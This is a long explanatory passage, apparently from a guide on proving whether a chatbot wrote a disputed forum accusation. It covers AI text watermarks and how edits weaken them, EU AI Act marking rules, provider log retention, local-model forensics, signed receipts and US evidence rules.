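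In principle, a digital signature detects any change to a text. An earlier scheme called Bileve signs the first tokens of an answer and hides the signature in the tokens that follow. When Feng and colleagues ran it, the signature check failed on 91.1% of unaltered texts because the detector split them into different tokens from the ones the model had chosen. Every text passed when the researchers supplied the original tokens, but the accountant has only the words. Bileve also needed 512 tokens to carry the signature, in addition to the 44 it signed, so her 300-token text would be too short. Feng and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, although they used Bileve's official software and default settings.

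### Testing a detector when the key is secret

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that a provider could publish its detector, or keep it private and let others submit texts to it. A published key would let both sides repeat the test, but would also help people remove or forge the watermark. If the key is secret, the accountant has to rely on the company she is accusing, or on an independent expert whom the company allows to use the key under a confidentiality agreement.

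An opposing expert can still test a private detector by submitting texts without revealing where they came from. These should include the disputed text, human forum posts of similar length and subject, known answers from the chatbot, and edited copies of those answers. The company should fix the key, the software and the threshold before the test. It should also disclose how many keys and detection methods it tried, since choosing the best of many results would make the p-value too small.

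The human texts need to resemble the disputed one because false-positive rates vary with the subject and the key. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) measured these rates for 1,000 keys in each of several schemes. At a nominal rate of 1%, the green-list scheme averaged 1.00% on ordinary web text and 1.13% on program code, but on code 24% of its keys exceeded 1.5%. One version of SynthID wrongly flagged 34% of the code samples, while another flagged 0.99%. Careful calibration can prevent rates far above the nominal one in some settings. *DenMark* (2026), which describes a mark for models that don't write strictly from left to right, tested 100 keys at a nominal rate of 1% and found none above 0.98%.

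Very small p-values are hard to check by experiment. Sander and colleagues ran their detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages and found no more false positives than the theory allowed. But even if none of the million texts had produced a false positive, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million by the rule of three. If the accountant's expert tests 3,000 human posts and gets no hits, the same rule means the false-positive rate could be as high as 0.1%, about 200 times the 4.9 in a million calculated from the green tokens.

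The expert can also ask the company to run the disputed text with random keys that it has never used. If c of n random keys score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (c + 1) / (n + 1)

If the text is scored with 999 random keys and none scores as high as the real key, the p-value is one in 1,000. If many random keys also give high scores, the text is probably misleading the detector, perhaps because it repeats phrases. This check doesn't reveal the real key, but it can't show whether that key is one of the unreliable ones, so the expert also needs the real key's results on human-written posts.

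## Which AI text is watermarked in practice

A missing watermark counts against the poster's story only if the chatbot was adding one on 10 March 2026. ChatGPT and Claude weren't. Anthropic began marking Claude's text that August, and OpenAI announced a mark in October, both because of a European Union law. If the chatbot was Google's Gemini, a test might be worthwhile, since Google had already tried its SynthID-Text mark on live Gemini responses by 2024. To tell whether a text should be marked, even one written in December 2026, the accountant would need to know which product wrote it, where, and sometimes with what settings.

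### The European rules

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it as artificial. The rule covers text, images, audio and video, and has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, points out that most of the chatbots people used over the summer were in that group, so their providers could lawfully leave text unmarked until December.

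The law exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied, and some uses in criminal investigations (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The legal article requires the marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", but sets no minimum detection rate. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

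The extra time ran out on 2 December. By 5 December, no regulator appeared to have announced an investigation or a fine under the article, so it is still unclear how well a text mark has to work to satisfy the law.

The Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 June to help companies comply. Signing it is voluntary and adds no legal duties, but gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies. Information Age reports that the rules make an exception for "very short text", and the Code sets the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. The accountant's text, at 300 tokens, would be long enough, but a two-sentence accusation would not.

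The Code also calls for free detection tools, although providers may restrict access to those for text. Detection results should carry a digital signature, which would let a court check that a result came from the provider's detector. Detection should be interoperable by 2 February 2027, so that testers no longer need a separate system for each company. Providers can decide whether to log outputs or store a code calculated from each one for later matching.

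By August, 82 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the part of the Code for providers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. But some signatories may not be marking their text yet. In early September, OpenAI's *EU AI Act* guidance for customers still listed watermarks only for images and audio. If the accountant suspected Meta's or Microsoft's chatbot, she would need evidence about whether that chatbot's text was being marked on the date in question.

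### What each company marks

The table shows the position at the start of December 2026 for the three companies that have described their text marks.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | EU rollout announced on 5 October 2026 | New models from 2 August 2026, older ones later | Before August 2026 |
| Products | ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex; API only if the customer turns it on | Claude apps, coding tools, API and cloud partners | Gemini app and website |
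| Region | EU; API option worldwide | Worldwide | Not stated in its July announcement |
| Published detection rate | About 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, on psychology texts | None | Not stated in its July announcement |
| Who may use the text detector | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Certain kinds of organisation | Not stated in its July announcement |
| What a hit names | OpenAI | Claude, but no version | Not stated in its July announcement |

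Anthropic wrote on 14 August that future Claude models would mark their output and that older ones would start doing so over the coming months. A day earlier, however, Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, had written that Anthropic began marking Claude's output on 2 August.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models whose output is now marked. On 10 November it listed Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 with only one of three kinds of marking: marks in text from Anthropic's own products, marks in text from cloud partners, and credentials attached to files. By 3 December all four models had all three kinds. The list doesn't include the date marking began for each model, so an outsider can't tell whether a text that Opus 4.5 wrote in late November should have a mark.

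Knowing the exact version therefore isn't enough to tell whether a text is watermarked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out in February 2026 and wrote unmarked text in March. It now writes marked text with the same weights, because the mark comes from how the software picks tokens. Other models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, aren't on the list.

Anthropic warns that text from six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the mark if someone changes the temperature or either of two related settings, top-p and top-k. A programmer using the API might change these settings for ordinary reasons and weaken the mark without knowing it.

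Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. The mark also appears when people use supported models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Text that tests positive for the mark could therefore come from another company's product that runs on Claude, and the result wouldn't show whose servers produced the text.

OpenAI planned a narrower rollout, marking text for "eligible" ChatGPT and Codex users on all plans in the EU over the weeks after 5 October (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). It didn't explain what makes a user or an answer eligible, so it's unclear whether text would be marked if, for example, an American subscriber used ChatGPT on a trip to Paris. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that the rollout is complete.

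Customers of OpenAI's API anywhere in the world have been able to turn on the watermark for some models since 5 October, but it is off by default. If a business built the accountant's chatbot on OpenAI's API, that business would have chosen whether to use the watermark. She would have to ask the business for its settings and OpenAI for a test.

Google has given the fewest details. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) promotes SynthID but doesn't say which Gemini versions watermark their text, when they started, or how often detection fails. According to Search Engine Journal, Google says that SynthID watermarks text from the Gemini app and web experience. That description doesn't mention the Gemini API, so it would be risky to treat a missing watermark as evidence that a text didn't come from the API.

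Google and Anthropic both use the SynthID method, but with different keys, so the name doesn't identify a company. If an expert tested a Claude answer with Google's key, the result should look like that for unmarked text.

### How reliable OpenAI's mark is

OpenAI's watermark is called textGrain. In an interview for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), Li Xiang, first author on the technical paper about textGrain, gave the example of a model that is equally likely to write that the weather is "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. As with SynthID-Text, the average over all keys doesn't change, but any one key makes the choice less random.

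TextGrain measures this loss of randomness using entropy and keeps it within a set limit. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 70/30 choice has about 0.88 bits, so the mark in Li's example reduces entropy by about 0.12 bits. A higher limit makes the mark easier to detect but leaves less room for the model's answers to vary. Li said that settings tuned for English would need retuning for Chinese, so detection rates measured in English may not hold in other languages.

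The published figures are for a target false-positive rate of 1%. On psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which allows less choice of words. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

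Editing greatly affects detection. 樊 gives detection rates for 400-token texts after someone replaced some words with synonyms. The last two columns below show how strong the evidence from a test result would be, calculated from these rates and assuming that the original text was watermarked and the actual false-positive rate is 1%.

| Words replaced | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio for a hit | Probability that the text was marked after a miss, starting from 50% |
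|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92 | 7% |
| 10% | 66% | 66 | 26% |
| 25% | 17% | 17 | 46% |

If the poster changed only a quarter of his 220 words, or about 55, failing to detect a watermark would be almost worthless as evidence, though detecting one would still be useful.

A hit is also much weaker evidence here than in the earlier green-token example, which used a far stricter threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a university that tested 1,000 essays written without AI should expect about ten false hits. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark. Unless the company also discloses the score or uses a stricter threshold for a particular case, an expert couldn't justify a ratio above 100 from these figures.

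According to 樊, OpenAI says a text watermark can't show how much of a text a person wrote and how much the AI wrote, who owns the text or is legally responsible for it, which account produced it, or whether its contents are true. In the accountant's case, a hit would show that an OpenAI model had probably helped to produce the accusation. She would still need other evidence that the model had accused her by itself, and OpenAI couldn't use the watermark to find out whether the answer came from the poster's account.

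### Text that Claude only corrected

Claude's mark can appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread. Stan criticises Anthropic for this, because the AI Act exempts standard editing and the Commission gives grammar correction as an example. The mark is applied at the level of the model, which uses the same process for every answer, whether the user asked for a full draft or a small correction.

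But a light correction leaves few places for the mark to appear, so a test may miss it. The green-list test gives a rough estimate of the signal, although Claude uses a different method. Suppose Claude chose 20 of the accountant's 300 tokens and copied the other 280. With a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, the copied tokens should include about 70 green ones. Even if all 20 of Claude's tokens were green, the total would be 90 and z would be (90 − 75)/7.5, or 2, well below the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used. A heavier edit, such as making the accusation sound more professional, could produce a clear positive result even if the poster had invented the accusation himself.

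A separate part of Article 50 requires organisations that publish AI-written text on matters of public interest to tell readers that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A news article without a visible label may therefore still be entirely AI-written.

### Who can run the test

The accountant probably couldn't test the text herself. Anthropic offers its text detector to organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output for marks. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case. Neither company's description mentions private individuals or their lawyers, so she might have to persuade a newspaper or a university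 researcher to apply.

The companies are more open about other kinds of content. Anyone can check images and audio with the public tool described in OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), and Anthropic has a free checker for files. Claude attaches a signed record called a Content Credential to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images. The record is in the file's metadata, so it would be lost if someone copied the file's text into a forum.

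Chinese rules have the same limitation. According to 樊, they require AI providers to add a hidden label to a file's metadata, with details such as the provider's name or code and a number for the content. This label could identify the provider directly, and perhaps the individual output, but only if the original file survives.

OpenAI cites the risk of missed watermarks and false positives as a reason to keep text detectors private. Li adds that with unlimited access, someone could keep rewriting a text and testing it until the detector no longer found the watermark. Ball objects that people who receive AI content learn nothing from a watermark they can't read. The problem is worse in a dispute, because the company can test the text privately before deciding what to say, while the accountant has to ask for access.

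She may also have to ask several companies, since each detector recognises only its own company's mark, and every extra test adds a chance of error. If ten companies tested a human-written text, each with an independent false-positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

### When a missing mark means something

The value of a missing mark depends on how probable it is that the chatbot was marking its text at the time. Call this probability m. If h is the detection rate for marked text and f is the false-positive rate, then

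P(no hit, if the chatbot wrote the text) = m(1 − h) + (1 − m)(1 − f)

If another source without that mark wrote the text, the probability of no hit is 1 − f. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio.

OpenAI's figures for an unedited 400-token text are 92% for h and 1% for f. This example uses those figures and assumes a 50% probability, before testing, that the chatbot wrote the text. If the chatbot was certainly marking its text, finding no watermark lowers that probability to 7%. If there was only an even chance that it was marking its text, the probability falls to 35%. If it wasn't marking its text, the probability stays at 50%, however good the detector is.

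The date, place and product therefore have to come first, as these examples show.

| Claimed source of the text | Should it carry the provider's mark? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Claude, March 2026 | No |
| ChatGPT in France, late October 2026 | Unclear, because the rollout was under way |
| ChatGPT in France, after 2 December 2026 | Probably, if the text is long enough and the user was eligible |
| ChatGPT in the United States, December 2026 | Not by default |
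| Another company's chatbot using OpenAI's API | Only if that company turned the mark on |
| Claude app in any country, December 2026 | Yes, if the model is on Anthropic's list |
| An open-weight model on the poster's own computer | Only if the software he used adds one |

The last example will remain a gap because someone who runs a model on their own computer controls the software that picks the tokens and can leave the mark out. Text written before a provider adds marking to a model will also stay unmarked. In the accountant's case, the provider of ChatGPT or Claude therefore couldn't use a missing mark to deny that its model wrote the March text.

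A hit could still be informative, because marking began in August, after the text's supposed date. If the accusation had been on the forum unchanged since March, a hit for Claude's mark would have to be a false positive. If the poster first published the text in October and said he had saved it since March, a genuine mark would mean that Claude had written, translated or heavily edited that copy after marking began, and that the poster's account of its origin was wrong or incomplete.

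## Records kept by providers, users and devices

A log from 10 March could settle the accountant's dispute more directly than style or a watermark, by showing what the poster asked, what the chatbot answered and whether he changed the answer before posting it. But companies delete many conversations within weeks, and the surviving copies usually belong to the poster or the company, both of whom have something to lose.

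### What a useful record contains

The prompt, output, time and account would together show that the company's product gave this text to this user on this date, and whether the user asked a neutral question or told the chatbot to invent a theft. The record would also need a version identifier to establish which model wrote the text. An expert could replay the answer if the record included the rest of the input (the system prompt, saved memory, earlier turns and retrieved web pages) and the sampling settings and seed.

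Companies promise much less than this in their public policies. OpenAI says in its API documentation that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as the results of automated safety checks. For the Gemini API, Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists prompts, any context sent with them and the model's output. Neither description mentions the seed or the exact version. The companies may record these elsewhere, so the accountant's lawyer should ask for each item by name rather than just "the chat log".

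### How long companies keep conversations

The table applies the policies in force in early December 2026 to a text from 10 March. The retention periods for the chat apps come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Service | Normal retention | Would a text from 10 March still exist? |
|---|---|---|
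| ChatGPT, saved chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless he deleted it |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat | Up to 30 days | No |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days, longer for features that store conversations | Usually not |
| Claude app, saved chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless he deleted it |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Usually not |
| Gemini app, saved chat | 18 months, unless the user changes the period | Yes, unless he deleted it or chose three months |
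| Gemini app, temporary chat | 72 hours | No |
| Gemini API | 55 days | No |

If the poster used ChatGPT and never deleted the conversation, OpenAI should still have it. If he deleted it on 10 March, OpenAI would normally have erased it by 9 April. The accountant would also need to check which policies applied in March, since companies revise them.

Providers keep some copies longer. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a chat, the company keeps the chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. It keeps data connected with a user's feedback for five years, so if the poster gave Claude's accusation a thumbs-down, Anthropic could have a copy until March 2031. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, but it disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers. A copy without account details could prove that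 the chatbot produced the text, but not who asked for it.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the answer. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, which might show that something triggered a warning but not what the text said. Some organisations' accounts, by contrast, collect transcripts from Claude Code and similar apps on employees' machines, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default retention period of six years for them. If the contractor suspected of using a banned model worked through such an account, the organisation might still have the whole session.

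Anthropic's pages differ on how long it keeps ordinary API requests. *API and data retention* says the company doesn't keep conversation content by default, except for certain models, while *How long do you store my organization's data?* says it deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days. An investigator who needs last week's API answer therefore has to ask Anthropic whether it still has a copy. The exceptions are the Fable and Mythos models, whose prompts and outputs must be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers the models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this requirement began on 9 June 2026.

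The company that made the model may not hold the logs. When a business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the retained data stays with Amazon. Google keeps logs of all prompts and responses for Claude Fable and several GPT models on its own cloud service for up to 30 days. For most of its own models, it may log prompts only if a safety classifier finds something suspicious, and it may keep those logs for up to 90 days. A business that built the chatbot may have separate logs that it keeps for longer. Someone who first asks the wrong company for logs could easily use up the 30 days.

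A court can order a provider to keep chats that it would otherwise erase, as one did in 2025 during the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that the company was preserving deleted and temporary chats. Such an order only helps if it comes before the company erases the chat.

### Finding the text among stored answers

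A company that still has its logs needs a way to find one text among a huge number of others. The simplest is a hash, a short code that software calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, and two different texts almost never do. A provider could keep only the hashes, which is the optional logging that the EU's Code of Practice describes, and check later whether the accusation's hash is among them. But changing a single character produces an unrelated hash, so the match would fail if the forum turned straight quotation marks into curly ones. Standardising punctuation, spaces and capitals before calculating the hash avoids that problem, but it doesn't help if the poster changed a word.

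A near-match search instead breaks each text into overlapping runs of words, called shingles, and looks for stored answers that share many of them. An answer of 220 words contains 216 runs of five words. If the poster changed "did not steal" to "stole", only seven of those runs would disappear. The search would easily find the original, and comparing the two texts would reveal the edit.

The method also works after fairly heavy editing. If the poster replaced a quarter of the words at random, each five-word run would have a 0.75⁵, or about 24%, chance of staying intact. About 51 of the 216 runs would remain, far more than two unrelated texts would normally share. OpenAI's watermark detector missed most texts after that much editing. But replacing every fifth word would leave no five-word run intact. A search by meaning could still find the answer, although it would also find other answers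 about the same accountant.

Google already creates what it calls "anonymized shingles" from the logs of one restricted Gemini model. It does this to look for misuse, not to trace disputed texts.

Anyone who finds a match has to read the whole conversation. If the accusation appears in the prompt before it appears in the answer, the poster supplied the words and the chatbot repeated or corrected them. If the conversation took place after the forum post, someone, perhaps the accountant herself, may have pasted the post into the chatbot to ask about it.

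Searching everyone's chats also intrudes on people who have nothing to do with the case. Under Anthropic's policy for the Fable and Mythos models, staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, and a tamper-proof log records each access. An automatic search that returns only close matches would be less intrusive than having people read the chats. Searching only the poster's account around 10 March would be easier still to justify, but it would miss the conversation if he had used another account.

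### When the search finds nothing

"We found no record" is a much weaker statement than "our chatbot never wrote this". How much weaker depends on the probability, c, that the search would have found a record if the chatbot had written the text. Ignoring false matches, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is

P(no record, if the chatbot wrote it) / P(no record, if it didn't) = 1 − c

Suppose that, if the chatbot wrote the accusation, there is a 60% chance that the conversation is still stored. If it is, there is a 90% chance that the search covered the right account and product, and if it did, a 95% chance that it would recognise the edited text. Multiplying these gives a 51% chance (c) that the search would find the conversation. If the probability that the chatbot wrote the accusation was 50% before the search, finding nothing lowers it to 33%. If c were 99%, finding nothing would lower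 it to 1%.

A company's failure to find a record of the text therefore supports a denial only if the company explains what it searched. It should list the dates, accounts, products and regions covered, and say whether the search included temporary chats and copies held by cloud hosts. It should also say how much it had already deleted and whether its logging system had failed at any point.

An independent expert can test part of this by collecting 300 answers that other users saved from the chatbot in March, editing them lightly and asking the company to search for them. If the search found all 300, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three. But most people who can supply their March chats didn't delete them, so the test would give no information about deleted conversations, which may be the main issue with the poster.

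The company would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be searching for evidence against itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that no standard procedure exists for providers to disclose evidence to outside investigators. Without one, the two sides could agree on the search method in advance and have an independent expert observe the search.

Even a perfect match might not identify the version. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two names for the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable. More often, one name in the log covers several configurations, so the expert would also need the company's release records to show which changes had reached which servers by 10 March.

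### What the user can provide

A screenshot is the easiest record to fake. Anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser and then take a screenshot, without special software. An exported chat is little better by itself, because it is a file the user can edit.

A shared link is stronger evidence because the page comes from the company's server, where the poster can't normally edit the chatbot's answers. He can delete the link, though, so the accountant should save the page and ask someone independent to do the same. She should also check that the page includes the whole conversation, since the poster could have supplied the wording in an earlier turn. The page might still omit saved memories or personal instructions that influenced the answer.

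An API response usually comes with an identifier, a model name and a time. The user can edit these, but the provider can use the identifier to check the text against its own record until it deletes that record. OpenAI's Responses API stores responses for at least 30 days by default.

In the accountant's case, the poster could let an independent expert log in to his account and open the original conversation. If his export matched the company's copy, it would be hard to argue that he had altered it.

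### The 3M expert's prompts

A prompt history can show how someone produced a text, which even a perfect analysis of the finished text can't do. In January 2020 an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people. The manufacturer 3M, which had been responsible for maintaining the factory's gas detectors, hired an engineer to write an independent report for the lawsuits that followed. According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), one of the plaintiffs' lawyers found a five-page document that seemed to be AI-generated. The engineer's deposition, his sworn questioning before the trial, stopped for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT logs, which ran to about 350 pages.

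*Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) quotes an engineer's prompt asking for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The engineer also uploaded pictures of gas detectors and asked, "what am I looking at?", according to Plagiarism Today. The plaintiffs then called him as a witness themselves. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal. The verdict doesn't show how much the prompts influenced the jury.

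The logs showed that the engineer had asked ChatGPT for a particular conclusion and had needed help to recognise the equipment. A style test could not have shown either, though it might have suggested that ChatGPT wrote parts of the report. The logs also allow a more precise estimate of how much of the report came from ChatGPT. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that the plaintiffs put it at more than 80%. Someone could check that figure by searching ChatGPT's logged answers for near matches to the report's text.

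The logs were also fairly credible because they damaged the person who produced them. He had little reason to invent such prompts, although he could have left out others. By contrast, a chat in which the chatbot accused the accountant would help the forum poster shift the blame, so his copy needs more confirmation from the company's records.

Users do not always keep their prompts. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a case in which an expert and her research assistant used an AI tool to select documents for her to study. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the other side was entitled to information about that process. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a district judge has since held that such prompts are part of the basis for an expert's opinions, in a case where nobody had kept a complete record of them.

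### Models on the user's own computer

If the poster ran an open-weight model on his own computer, no company has a log, but the computer may contain one. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested three popular programs on clean Windows and Linux systems: LM Studio, a desktop chat app; Ollama, which runs models in the background and accepts typed commands; and llama.cpp, which the other two use to run models. Murtuza gave each program ten prompts, shut the computer down and searched the disk.

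| Program and how Murtuza used it | Prompts found | Answers found |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | All | All, with times, model names and settings |
| Ollama, typed commands | All | None in the history file |
| llama.cpp, prompt included in the launch command | All | None in the command history |
| llama.cpp, interactive chat | None | None |

Ollama's history file also leaves out prompts from other programs, although its server log can contain full prompts and answers if the user has turned on detailed logging. The only copy of an interactive llama.cpp chat may be in the computer's memory, and that copy is lost when the program closes.

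Records from these programs can identify a model version better than those from many online services. Ollama stores the hashes of a model's files, so an investigator can determine exactly which weights were on the computer. The model file also records how much the weights have been rounded. If the prompt and settings have survived too, an expert can use those weights to calculate how likely the model was to produce the disputed text. A model file alone shows only that the user could have run that model.

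LM Studio may also keep text from documents that the user attached to a chat, even after he deletes the originals. If the poster had given the model a page of rumours about the accountant, its text might still be there. Requests that other programs sent to LM Studio appear in a separate history, not among its ordinary chats.

LM Studio stores chats as readable text, so the user can edit or delete them as easily as an exported conversation. Each chat's file name includes the time it began, which an investigator can compare with Windows records of when the program ran. Murtuza recovered everything from LM Studio, but on a new system examined right after the test. After nine months of normal use, the poster's computer might have overwritten any deleted data.

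Murtuza suggests that choosing llama.cpp over LM Studio may itself indicate that a suspect wanted to avoid leaving traces. This seems like weak evidence, because many programmers use llama.cpp for more control over how the model runs.

### Signing the answer when the model writes it

Under version attestation, the provider would give the user a signed receipt with each answer. As soon as the model finished, the server would calculate separate hashes of the answer, the full input and the weights. It would add the settings, seed and time, then sign everything with a secret key. Anyone could later use the provider's public key to check that the receipt was genuine, then check that the disputed text matched the answer's hash.

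If the accusation matched a valid receipt from 10 March, the company could hardly deny producing it. The hash wouldn't match if the poster had changed "did not steal" to "stole". Hashing each sentence separately would show which sentence he had changed, provided the forum had left the rest unchanged.

However, a signature proves only who signed a statement, so a signed receipt could still be false. A provider could, by mistake or on purpose, sign a receipt for one version while its servers were running another. It could also put a false date on the receipt unless an independent service stamped the time, and anyone who stole the provider's signing key could sign false receipts. The receipt wouldn't show who was using the account. A missing receipt wouldn't prove that the model didn't write the text, because the poster might have thrown the receipt away.

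*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes a related system for AI agents, which are programs that use tools and can give tasks to other agents. Each record of an interaction has a signature and includes the hash of the record before it, so changing an old record would invalidate all the later ones. The records contain hashes instead of the text, so a company could keep them even after deleting the conversations. But a company that controlled all the records could rebuild the whole series, and an outsider would need a copy of a recent hash to detect this. An answer the company never recorded would also be missing from the series.

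In Zhou's certificates, the provider's name, the model's identifier and its version number represent the model. Someone still has to check that this model really ran, either with special hardware that reports which software it is running or by replaying some of the answers. After n successful replays, Zhou gives an upper limit on how far the system can differ from the declared model:

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

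where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 100 successful replays and an α of 5%, the limit is about 3%, the same as the rule of three gives. The method suits some models better than others. In Zhou's tests of nine models from seven providers, how consistently a model repeated its answers varied by a factor of 5.8. Computing cost is probably not the main obstacle, since the system added less than 0.02% to the running time.

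The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the Act doesn't define version attestation. A general chatbot answering a question about an accountant probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

### What to preserve first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence they can reach first, even if longer-lived evidence would prove more. They put the evidence about an AI system in this order:

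1. The memory of the chips running the model
2. The complete input that the model received
3. Network traffic and requests to outside tools while they are in transit
4. The server's ordinary memory
5. Logs of requests and responses
6. The documents that the system can search
7. Saved records of an agent's actions, and its memory
8. The weights
9. The training data and records of how the developer trained the model

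The first four usually disappear unless somebody recorded them when the model answered. In a dispute like the accountant's, the practical order must also include evidence from the poster and the forum.

The accountant should save the forum post immediately, with its address and the time, because the poster could edit or delete it. On the same day, she should ask every company that might have a log to preserve it, including the model's developer, any cloud host and the business that runs the chatbot. If the poster used a temporary Gemini chat, Google keeps it for only 72 hours. If he may have run a model on his own computer and the computer is still on, an examiner with permission should copy its memory before anyone shuts it down.

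Next, she should ask the poster not to delete the conversation, and to export it along with any notes the chatbot has saved about him. She should also save any web pages about her that the chatbot might have retrieved, then collect sample answers before the next update. The March weights and the company's release records will probably last longest, but she should ask for them in the first letter too, since the company may not keep old versions forever. Whoever collects a file should calculate its hash straight away and record who handles it afterwards, because a court may ask for proof that nobody has changed it.

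If the accountant doesn't start until December, the logs that are deleted after 30 or 55 days will already be gone. Her best chance is that the poster never deleted the chat.

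## What courts require of such evidence

Even if the poster kept the chat, the accountant still has to get it admitted as evidence and persuade a jury with it. In a US federal court, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to show that it is what they claim, and the threshold is low. Rule 702 requires an expert's testimony to be reliable, which is harder to satisfy. The jury then decides from all the evidence whether the chatbot wrote the accusation. Her case might go to a state court instead, but many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones.

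### Why admitting a text doesn't prove its source

Under Rule 901, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that an item is genuine. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, calls this standard "a mild one" in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2025).

The evidence the accountant needs depends on what she claims the text is. If she offers it as a post on the forum, her testimony that she saw it there is enough. If she offers it as an answer that the chatbot gave on 10 March, she needs evidence that the chatbot gave it. The poster could testify that he typed the question and copied the answer. She can't repeat what he told her, because that would be hearsay, an out-of-court statement used to prove that what it asserts is true. If he won't testify, Rule 901 allows her to rely on the text's distinctive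 characteristics, such as the chatbot's usual phrases, together with the circumstances.

Suppose the poster does testify, and the judge thinks there is only a 30% chance that he is telling the truth. The judge should normally still admit the text, because reasonable jurors could believe him. The company's engineers then describe their unsuccessful search for the conversation, and the jurors put the chance at 40%. The text is in evidence as the chatbot's answer, but the accountant has failed to prove that the chatbot wrote it. She could also win even if the judge excludes her style expert, because the jury could still believe the poster.

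The company would need more than a general argument that chatbot answers are easy to fake. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) cites a 2019 appeal in which a defendant wanted to show the jury how easily someone can fake a text message. The appeals court held that the trial judge had properly excluded the demonstration because the defendant hadn't connected it to the messages in his case. The accountant's opponents would therefore need evidence about this text, such as a forum record showing that the poster had edited it.

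### Logs, certificates and business records

A party can often authenticate a computer record with a certificate instead of a live witness. The table lists the main options.

| Rule | What the party supplies | What the other side can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(1) | A witness who knows what the item is | Whether the witness is right |
| 901(b)(9) | A description of the system and evidence that it produces accurate results | Whether it worked properly on the day |
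| 902(11) | A certificate that an organisation made and kept the record routinely | Whether the record is trustworthy |
| 902(13) | A qualified person's certificate that an accurate electronic system generated the record | Whether the information is reliable |
| 902(14) | A qualified person's certificate that a copy matches the original data, usually because their hashes match | Whether the original was true |

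A matching hash would show that the expert's copy of the exported chat is identical to the file on the poster's computer, but it wouldn't rule out that the poster edited the file before the expert copied it.

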